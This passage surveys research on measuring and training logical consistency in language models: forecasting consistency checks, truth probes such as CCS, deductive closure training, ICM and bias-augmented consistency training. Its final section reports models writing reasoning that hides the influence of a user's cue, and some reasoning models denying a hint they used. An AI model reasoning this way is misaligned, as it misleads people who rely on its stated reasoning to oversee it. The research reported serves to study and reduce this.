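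The team tested eight language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The team ran most of them both with and without instructions to reason before answering, and counted each set-up as a separate forecaster. Every forecaster answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each check, except o1-preview, which answered 50 for each check because of its cost. The team gave the forecasters each question separately.

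The table shows how strongly the arbitrage score correlates with the Brier score across forecasters. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed each check.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news |
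|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
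| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions. For negation, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites but −0.36 on the news questions. Taken literally, the negative figure means that forecasters that respected negation better on the news questions were slightly worse at predicting the news.

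These figures are based on at most 14 forecasters. The team lists 15 but excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the correlation. If there were no relation, 14 independent points would still give a correlation beyond ±0.53 about one time in twenty. The −0.36 for negation is therefore compatible with no relation. The 0.92 is too large to attribute to chance, even as the highest of many correlations, and the conditional check also did well on the news questions.

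Paleka and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that more capable models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy. They compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that doesn't test consistency. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from the news, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks combined. (The combined frequentist score had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.) So a consistency score can help rank forecasters before anybody knows the outcomes, but the correlation doesn't show that making a given forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

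### The forecaster that always answers 50%

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies more than the negation rule. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes the paraphrase and expected-evidence checks (for the latter, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Going through the rest of the table, the same forecaster also passes consequence, and, or, and and-or, which makes seven checks out of ten. It fails only three:

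- *But* requires 0.5 to equal 0.5 + 0.5.
- *Conditional* requires 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.
- *Double conditional* requires 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.

On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy. That may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that a model can do well on the other seven checks by keeping its forecasts near 50%, even though this gives it a mediocre Brier score (0.25 if every forecast is exactly 50%). This weakens any link between those seven checks and accuracy.

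Adding checks therefore makes it harder for a forecaster to pass by hedging. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would need a consistent picture of the world to pass many kinds of check at once, and they suggest letting an adversary choose the checks during training. But even with more checks, a consistent picture can still be false. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

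### Repairing forecasts by trading them against each other

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which applies this kind of repair automatically at run time. It takes an ordinary model's forecasts on the original question and related ones, and returns the probability to which a trader would move the original question.

ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still conflict. Suppose the underlying model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining 50% and 60%, which gives about 55%. But when asked the first paraphrase, it combines 60% and 70% and answers about 65%. To shrink such gaps, the team applied the procedure to its own output up to four times. The number of model calls grows very quickly, and they estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500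 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only a few checks. The table gives the results on news questions after four rounds (for expected evidence, four successive repairs with new related questions).

| Checks used for the repair | Failures on those checks | Mean arbitrage score, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o-mini alone) | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
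| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved the checks it used, but its effect on other checks varied. After the negation repair, failures of the "and" rule rose from 20% to 65%, and the average over all ten checks got worse. This can happen even when the original forecasts satisfy the "and" rule. For example, a model might give 50% to $P$, 50% to $\lnot P$, 40% to "P and Q", and 30% to the negation of "P and Q". The negation repair leaves $P$ at 50% but moves "P and Q" from 40% to about 55%, which breaks the rule because "P and Q" can't be more likely than $P$.

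The repairs also had mixed effects on accuracy. Negation repair made the Brier score about 9% worse, while the paraphrase and expected-evidence repairs made it 5–6% better. Paleka and colleagues conclude that there was no reliable improvement. One likely reason for the loss is that models forecast negated questions less well, so the repair mixes a good forecast with a worse one. Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, even though the answer to one determines the answer to the other. The gains from the other two repairs may have come merely from averaging several attempts, which cancels some random error. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten answers to the same question, without using related questions, the Brier score improved by 6.6%.

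### Larger tests of recent models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on stock prices. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. They then asked separately about all 14 events that can be built from those ranges, such as a return in the lowest range or in either of the middle two. Instead of picking particular rules, they searched for the most profitable set of bets on all 14 events together:

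$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{i\omega}-p_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$ (negative for a bet against it), $p_i$ is the model's probability, and $M_{i\omega}$ is 1 if the event occurs in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. Prices stay fixed this time, and capping the total stakes keeps the profit finite. In one case a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each range and a third against the combination makes a sure profit of a third of the 3.34-point gap, or 0.011 units.

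This profit equals the largest change to any one forecast when the forecasts are made consistent with the smallest possible adjustments. If an event is forecast at 0.9 and its negation at 0.3, the profit is 0.1, because moving each forecast by 0.1 gives 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1. Like the 2023 negation score, it doesn't penalise gaps near 0% or 100% more heavily, but it detects every contradiction among the events, including those that no named rule covers.

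The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in consistency and only 32 in accuracy, which makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters on a limited budget.

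The correlation is open to the same doubt as the earlier ones, and it could also reflect memorization. The stock data come from August to December 2025, and several of the models may have been trained on later data. A model that had memorized how the stock prices moved would be both accurate and consistent even if it were bad at forecasting.

In the follow-up experiments, most of which used GPT-OSS-120B, the inconsistency depended strongly on how the questions were asked. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% raised the inconsistency significantly, and the worst of the irrelevant remarks raised it roughly tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the inconsistency almost to zero. Filbry and colleagues similarly found fewer violations within a single chat.

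That last result may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on prediction-market events, reports excellent consistency for most models. Its checks compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event, and the model may have seen those outcomes side by side.

### Training forecasters

Training on real outcomes can improve consistency as a side effect. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on them. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how well the stated confidence matched the result, but not on whether answers agreed with each other. The trained model became more accurate and also did much better on the long-term consistency checks of Paleka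 and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model for both consistency and accuracy. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a nested series (such as winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%) and, where possible, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question separately, giving its reasons. The team then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to read all the forecasts and reasons in a group and correct the forecasts. Its training gave about equal weight to penalties for a poor Brier score on the original questions, violations of the consistency rules, and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

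On 1,587 questions released after training, the corrected forecasts had a 9.3% better Brier score and far fewer contradictions. Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. In the table, negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 100% | Nested events in the wrong order |
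|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten answers to one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts, no training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

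Removing the penalty for inconsistency left the gain in accuracy intact (the small difference between the versions with and without it is well within chance). Removing the related questions also barely reduced accuracy. The gain came from access to the reasons together with training on real outcomes, not from consistency. The penalty did make contradictions fall much further, without measurably reducing accuracy. Yuan and colleagues rightly say that their full method combines the two gains better than any alternative they tried.

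Both untrained methods in the table produce perfectly consistent forecasts, but one method's forecasts are less accurate than those it started from. The other method moves each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set. By a standard result in geometry, this cannot increase the group's total squared error, but it can make individual forecasts less accurate. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The method would change both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the total squared error falls, but the first forecast goes from exactly right to five percentage points too high.

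Other proposals would train models without using outcomes. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes a label-free penalty for incoherent probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) turns bets of limited complexity into a training objective. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their trader's profit as the reward, since a program can calculate it exactly without a learned judge.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in context. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, but they did over roughly the first five answers. Fine-tuning the model to avoid the drift reduced it substantially without reducing accuracy.

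## Training a model to satisfy logical relations

When several sets of answers satisfy a logical rule, a training method needs a way to choose among them, and the results depend at least as much on how it chooses as on the rule. Yuan and colleagues could use real outcomes because their forecasting questions eventually resolved. For questions without known outcomes, researchers have tried using the most prominent patterns in a model's activations, the model's own probabilities, how well labels predict one another, and the model's judgments on simpler questions.

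### Looking for truth in a model's activations

As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to predict the next word. A model that has learned to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even if its activations contain information about what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read that information directly. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't change the model's weights. It trains only a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability. It has four steps:

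1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the easiest difference for the probe to find would be the last word.
4. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x)+b)$. Here $\tilde\phi(x)$ stands for the adjusted activations, $\theta$ and $b$ are the numbers to be learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

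The training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

$$\left[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is the squared deviation from the negation rule. The second penalises hedging, since it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Either term would be useless alone, because a probe could satisfy the first by always answering 50% and the second by giving 0% to both versions.

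| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ and compares the result with 50%. But the last two rows of the table have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end without labels, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, whereas under reversed labels it would be labelled "true" if either part was.

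CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions on topics such as film reviews and common sense. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had trained on most of the test sets. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

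Another test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, which can lead a model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that a probe can find correct answers when a model's output is wrong, though it comes from one model and one kind of misleading prompt.

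### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model's activations other than truth would satisfy the negation rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rule excludes almost nothing. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an odd number of letters, a probe can output $p(x^+)=1$ and $p(x^-)=0$ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, even if the property has nothing to do with the correct answer. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe has a counterpart with the same loss that classifies the questions in any chosen way.

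These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a probe as simple as the one in CCS can express them, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In the first, they used prompts containing film reviews and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

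Real prompts don't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether she considered the review positive. The CCS probe then predicted Alice's opinion, and its output depended little on the review. The prompt practically instructs the reader to agree with Alice, which weakens this result as evidence against CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probe may not represent her beliefs at all, and might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice or both words appear once. In either case, the probe satisfies the loss without tracking the review.

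Their third experiment avoids the repeated words. The prompt starts with example answers in which Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. They did well on all other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn.

The negation rule may not be the reason CCS works when it does. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Principal component analysis doesn't use the rule when applied to the difference between the two versions of each question, but its predictions agreed with those of CCS more than chance would explain. An earlier analysis they cite found it about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns's own experiments.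 CCS's success therefore seems to come mostly from pairing the two versions and removing the effect of the last word. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), that adjustment removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and CCS implicitly assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

Burns suggested in 2022 that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, a model must keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could have its own feature. Adding rules beyond negation might not help much either, since a simulated character's beliefs can satisfy those rules too.

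Even with a short list of features, we would still have to tell them apart, and having people label more questions would not always be enough. A few labelled questions can distinguish two features that disagree about something people can check. But "what is true" and "what experts believe" disagree only where the experts are wrong, and nobody can supply the correct labels for those questions.

### Training on what a text implies

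CCS leaves the model's answers as they were. Deductive closure training fine-tunes the model itself on statements that fit together. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) sets two goals for a model. It should be *coherent*, meaning that it doesn't give high probability to two incompatible statements. It should also be *complete*, meaning that if it gives high probability to a statement, it gives high probability to whatever that statement implies. The procedure is:

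1. Start with a seed text, which can be a fact from a trusted source, new information from a user, or something the model wrote.
2. Have the model generate further statements that the seed implies, and others that contradict it.
3. Find the most probable set of these statements that is consistent.
4. Fine-tune the model on that set.

The published example starts from a false seed, "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and one of the implied statements is "The UK is famous for country music". Suppose the model also generates the contradicting statement "Country music originated in the American South". Suppose further that it gives the three statements probabilities of 60%, 30% and 80%. These conflict, because the first and third can't both be true, and the second should be at least as probable as the first. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels gives a score for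 each consistent way of labelling the statements:

| UK origin (60%) | UK famous for it (30%) | American origin (80%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| False | True | True | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| False | True | False | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
| False | False | False | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

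The third row is selected, so the model trains on the American origin and rejects the seed, which it had rated more likely true than false. Like ArbitrageForecaster, the method uses related questions to correct the answer to the original one, but it also changes the model's weights. If the developer trusts the seed and fixes it as true, only the first row remains. Training then teaches the model what follows from the new information.

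The correction works only if the model is mostly right about the related statements. With probabilities of 80%, 70% and 40%, the first row would score 0.336 and no other row would exceed 0.084. The model would then train on two false statements and become more confident in them.

Treating beliefs as either true or false causes two further problems. First, the method counts a statement as implied if it is very probable given the seed, which is weaker than logical implication. For example, a style of music can become famous far from where it began. If each step in a chain of three is 90% reliable, the last statement has about a 73% chance of following from the first. Second, making beliefs consistent can remove justified uncertainty. If exactly one of three lottery tickets will win, a model is right to give each ticket a two-thirds chance of losing, but all three can't lose. The most probable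 consistent set must therefore include one ticket winning, and training on it would make the model treat a guess as true. The method therefore suits settled facts better than open questions.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that make sense together, then fine-tunes the model on them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* for pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The model receives a set of claims, such as "The answer is 5" for a mathematics problem, each of which needs the label "true" or "false".

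Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Its score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the model sees all the other claims with their labels and then gives a probability to this claim's label. The sum is high if the model can infer every label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between pairs of labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. (Wen and colleagues define the function inside $I$ as 1 for consistent pairs, but since the score subtracts $I$, it has to count the inconsistent ones.)

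A small example of theirs shows why the score needs both parts. It has four claims, which amount to:

- $x_1$: a lie does less harm than an honest answer
- $x_2$: an honest answer does less harm than a lie
- $x_3$: cheating on a software test does less harm than producing code that works
- $x_4$: producing code that works does less harm than cheating on a software test

The sensible labels are false, true, false, true. If the model assigns each of them 90% probability given the other three, their mutual predictability is $4\log 0.9=-0.42$. If all four claims are instead labeled "true", the model may well assign a high probability to each label whatever the claim says, because the other three are also "true". At 97% each, mutual predictability is $4\log 0.97=-0.12$, so these uninformative labels score higher than the sensible ones.

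This solution breaks the logical rule, because a lie can't do both less harm and more harm than an honest answer. But subtracting a penalty for contradictions isn't enough to rule it out. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha=50$, which gives the sensible labels a score of −21.1. The uniform labels contain two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, so they score −6.1 − 4 = −10.1, which is still higher. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes contradictions directly.

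The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical relation to claims already in the set.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims involved and choose the one with the highest score. The older label may be the one that changes.
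5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by an amount $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and repeat from step 2.

Occasionally accepting a lower score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly. With the published settings, the search accepts a one-point drop in score about 90% of the time at the start and about 43% of the time by the 2,000th step. The search needed two to four steps per claim on average.

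Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. In GSM8K verification, the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges proposed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two. The table shows accuracy on new examples, in percent.

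| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model with a prompt) | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| One human annotator per example | – | – | 65.5 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Benchmark's reference labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |

On the first two tasks, ICM comes within about a point of training on the reference labels. The GSM8K reference labels aren't entirely independent of language models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps. On Alpaca, ICM does better than labels from single annotators, but it disagrees with the majority of four annotators on almost a third of the test examples.

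These results surprised the team, who suspected they had accidentally trained on the real labels. They repeated the experiments after removing the labels from the files, and one member replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. Llama may still have seen the benchmarks during pretraining, but its near-chance performance without ICM makes this less worrying.

The test closest to the intended use was picking which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models outperform people. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have held the model back. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on the bloggers' own statements of their gender.

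Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to these results and that the consistency rule mainly prevents collapse, in which the search gives every example the same label. When they removed the rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search rarely collapsed. On Alpaca it almost always did, so the rule was essential there. As they state it for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers can't both be true. This would still allow the search to label every answer false.

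ICM also depends on which concepts are already salient in the pretrained model, so it can't recover a preference that only the developer holds. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems singled out the sun.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar's objection that too many features satisfy logical rules. It does exclude arbitrary properties, such as an odd number of letters, unless the model can easily infer them from examples. It wouldn't necessarily exclude Alice's opinions, because if a model can predict them, labels that follow them are mutually predictable and can be perfectly consistent. ICM still reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, which is somewhat reassuring because "what most people believe" is a coherent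 alternative to truth there. But people know the answers to those questions, and the text a model learns from often corrects the misconceptions, so the result is weaker evidence about questions on which nearly all the available text is wrong.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with labels that were equally accurate but had their errors scattered at random. ICM's labels always produced better results, and they suspect this is because the labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes probably follow a pattern too, which makes them hard to detect by looking for disagreement.

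The team also used a faster variant of ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies without human help. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained on production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, assigned the scores, so they reflect that model's preferences. In a direct test, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to write the principles such an assistant follows and check that the model interprets them as intended.

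### Rewarding judges for agreeing with their own simpler verdicts

Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdicts on a full ruleset agree with its verdicts on single rules, which are easier to judge. Before training, they asked the original model about each rule separately, twice, and stored its answers as "yes" (a violation), "no" or "unsure". They combined these answers into a target for the full-ruleset verdict, which is "yes" if any rule gets a "yes", "no" if every rule gets a "no", and "unsure" otherwise.

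The two answers about a rule can differ, so the combined verdict is a matter of probability. Let $a_i$ be the share of answers about rule $i$ that were not "yes", and $b_i$ the share that were "no". The model in training sees all the rules, gives a verdict, and receives the probability of that verdict as its reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}1-\prod_i a_i & \text{for "yes"}\\[2pt] \prod_i a_i-\prod_i b_i & \text{for "unsure"}\\[2pt] \prod_i b_i & \text{for "no"}\end{cases}$$

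Suppose there are two rules. The original model answered "yes" once and "no" once on the first, so $a_1=0.5$ and $b_1=0.5$. It answered "no" once and "unsure" once on the second, so $a_2=1$ and $b_2=0.5$. The reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "yes", 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for "unsure", and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "no". The three rewards always sum to 1, and the model gets the highest reward by giving the verdict that its earlier answers make most likely.

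Liao and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of consistent reasoning, but it worked poorly. The models contradict themselves so often that generating enough consistent examples took a lot of computation, and models trained on these examples still tended to do badly on new scenarios. Liao and colleagues give no figures for these preliminary attempts.

They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Smaller rewards encouraged the model to list a verdict for every rule and to make its overall verdict follow from that list. The model could become consistent by changing how it judged individual rules, so they added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to single-rule questions.

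On 500 new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full ruleset but only 3.7% on single rules, so training mostly changed the verdicts the team wanted to change. Its reasoning about the full ruleset also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens (word fragments) and covered individual rules in more depth. This suggests some of the original inconsistency came from skipping over rules.

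The same recipe produced a much worse judge from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Its inconsistency also fell substantially, but after training it answered "yes" to the full ruleset almost every time, meaning that it found a violation in nearly every reply. Such a judge is no use for telling good replies from bad ones, even if it is consistent. For its single-rule verdicts to agree with these answers, it must also have answered "yes" to at least one individual rule in most scenarios.

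With many rules, the reward can easily favor a wrong verdict, because it includes every mistake in the original single-rule verdicts and one false alarm is enough to decide the outcome. Suppose a reply breaks none of the 57 rules, but the original model wrongly finds a violation 5% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is $0.95^{57}$, or about 5%, so the average reward for wrongly answering "yes" (the reply breaks at least one rule) would be about 0.95. Even an error rate of 1% per rule would give an average of 0.44. Many of the rules are also matters of style, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", and a judge can easily decide that an ordinary reply breaks them.

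Other single-rule verdicts are debatable. In one published scenario, a chatbot refused to supply a liquid-only crash diet but offered a strict plan of two meals a day. Gemma found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it saw all the rules. Its reasoning both times treated whether this was regulated advice as a close call. The reward favours the single-rule verdict in such cases, without any evidence that it is better.

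Liao and colleagues also tried keeping the judge fixed and having a model rewrite the rules. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios consistent, but made about 4% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities, such as putting safety rules ahead of rules about tone. The people responsible for the rules can read and reject a written priority, unlike the reward. Liao and colleagues did not test whether a more consistent judge would also train better chatbots.

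## Bias-augmented consistency training

Liao and colleagues had no neutral way to choose between conflicting verdicts. But when an irrelevant remark in the prompt changes a model's answer, the natural choice is to keep the answer it gives without the remark. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) built a training method (BCT) on this idea in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted to stabilise the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

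### Reasoning that bends towards a cue

Language models often do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. People could also check this text for flawed or undesirable reasoning, but this works only if the text reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

A model's stated reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. In one published example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to decide whether a property buyer should get $20,000 off the price because a farmhouse on the land had burned down. When asked the question alone, the model correctly chose C, that the buyer gets no credit. When the user first said that in their experience A usually holds, the model listed the facts of the case and concluded A. Its reasoning didn't mention the user's remark.

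Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that if every example question in a prompt had the answer "(A)", models wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" for a new question too. Chua and colleagues use "bias" for a cue in the prompt that pushes the model towards an answer, and "biased reasoning" for the resulting rationalisation. They read 1,040 answers that followed a cue, covering nine kinds of bias. For seven of the nine, no answer acknowledged the cue's influence. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), later work extended the finding to dedicated reasoning models, some of which denied seeing a hint while using it.

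A single biased answer can be internally consistent. In another example, GPT-3.5 wrote on the clean prompt that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. On a prompt biased towards B, it wrote that oil can break down and increase the nutrients on net. The two arguments conflict, though somebody who knows nothing about soil might find either one convincing.

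Chua and colleagues therefore treat unfaithful reasoning as a kind of inconsistency. They count an explanation as faithful if reading it lets people predict what the model will do on other relevant inputs. Someone who had read the first explanation about oil would expect the model to choose A again, but the cue makes that prediction fail. The explanation on one prompt conflicts with the behaviour on another, so this is a violated invariance in which $g$ adds a cue to the question.

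This definition is fairly lenient about whether the written reasoning causes the answer. People could perfectly predict a model that always gave the same answer and the same reasoning, even if that reasoning had nothing to do with how it chose the answer.

### The training procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question on a clean prompt, without any cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
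2. Choose one of the options at random and add a remark that favours it. This produces the biased prompt.
3. Pair the biased prompt with the reasoning and answer from step 1.
4. Fine-tune the model on many such pairs.

If $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde x$ the biased prompt and $\theta_0$ the model's weights before training, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum \log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

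This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on pseudo-labels, except that the target $y$ is a response to a different prompt from the one the model sees in training.

In one published training question, Jane thought today was 3/11/2002, but it is in fact March 12, and the model is asked for the date one week ago. Given this question alone, GPT-3.5 wrote that today is a day later than Jane thought, subtracted seven days, and chose D, 03/05/2002. The researchers then added "If you ask me, my answer would be E" to the question, where E was 03/06/2002. The training pair consists of the question with this remark and the original reasoning, which ends in D. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write that reasoning when a user has suggested E, and neither building the pair nor training on it requires knowing that D is correct.

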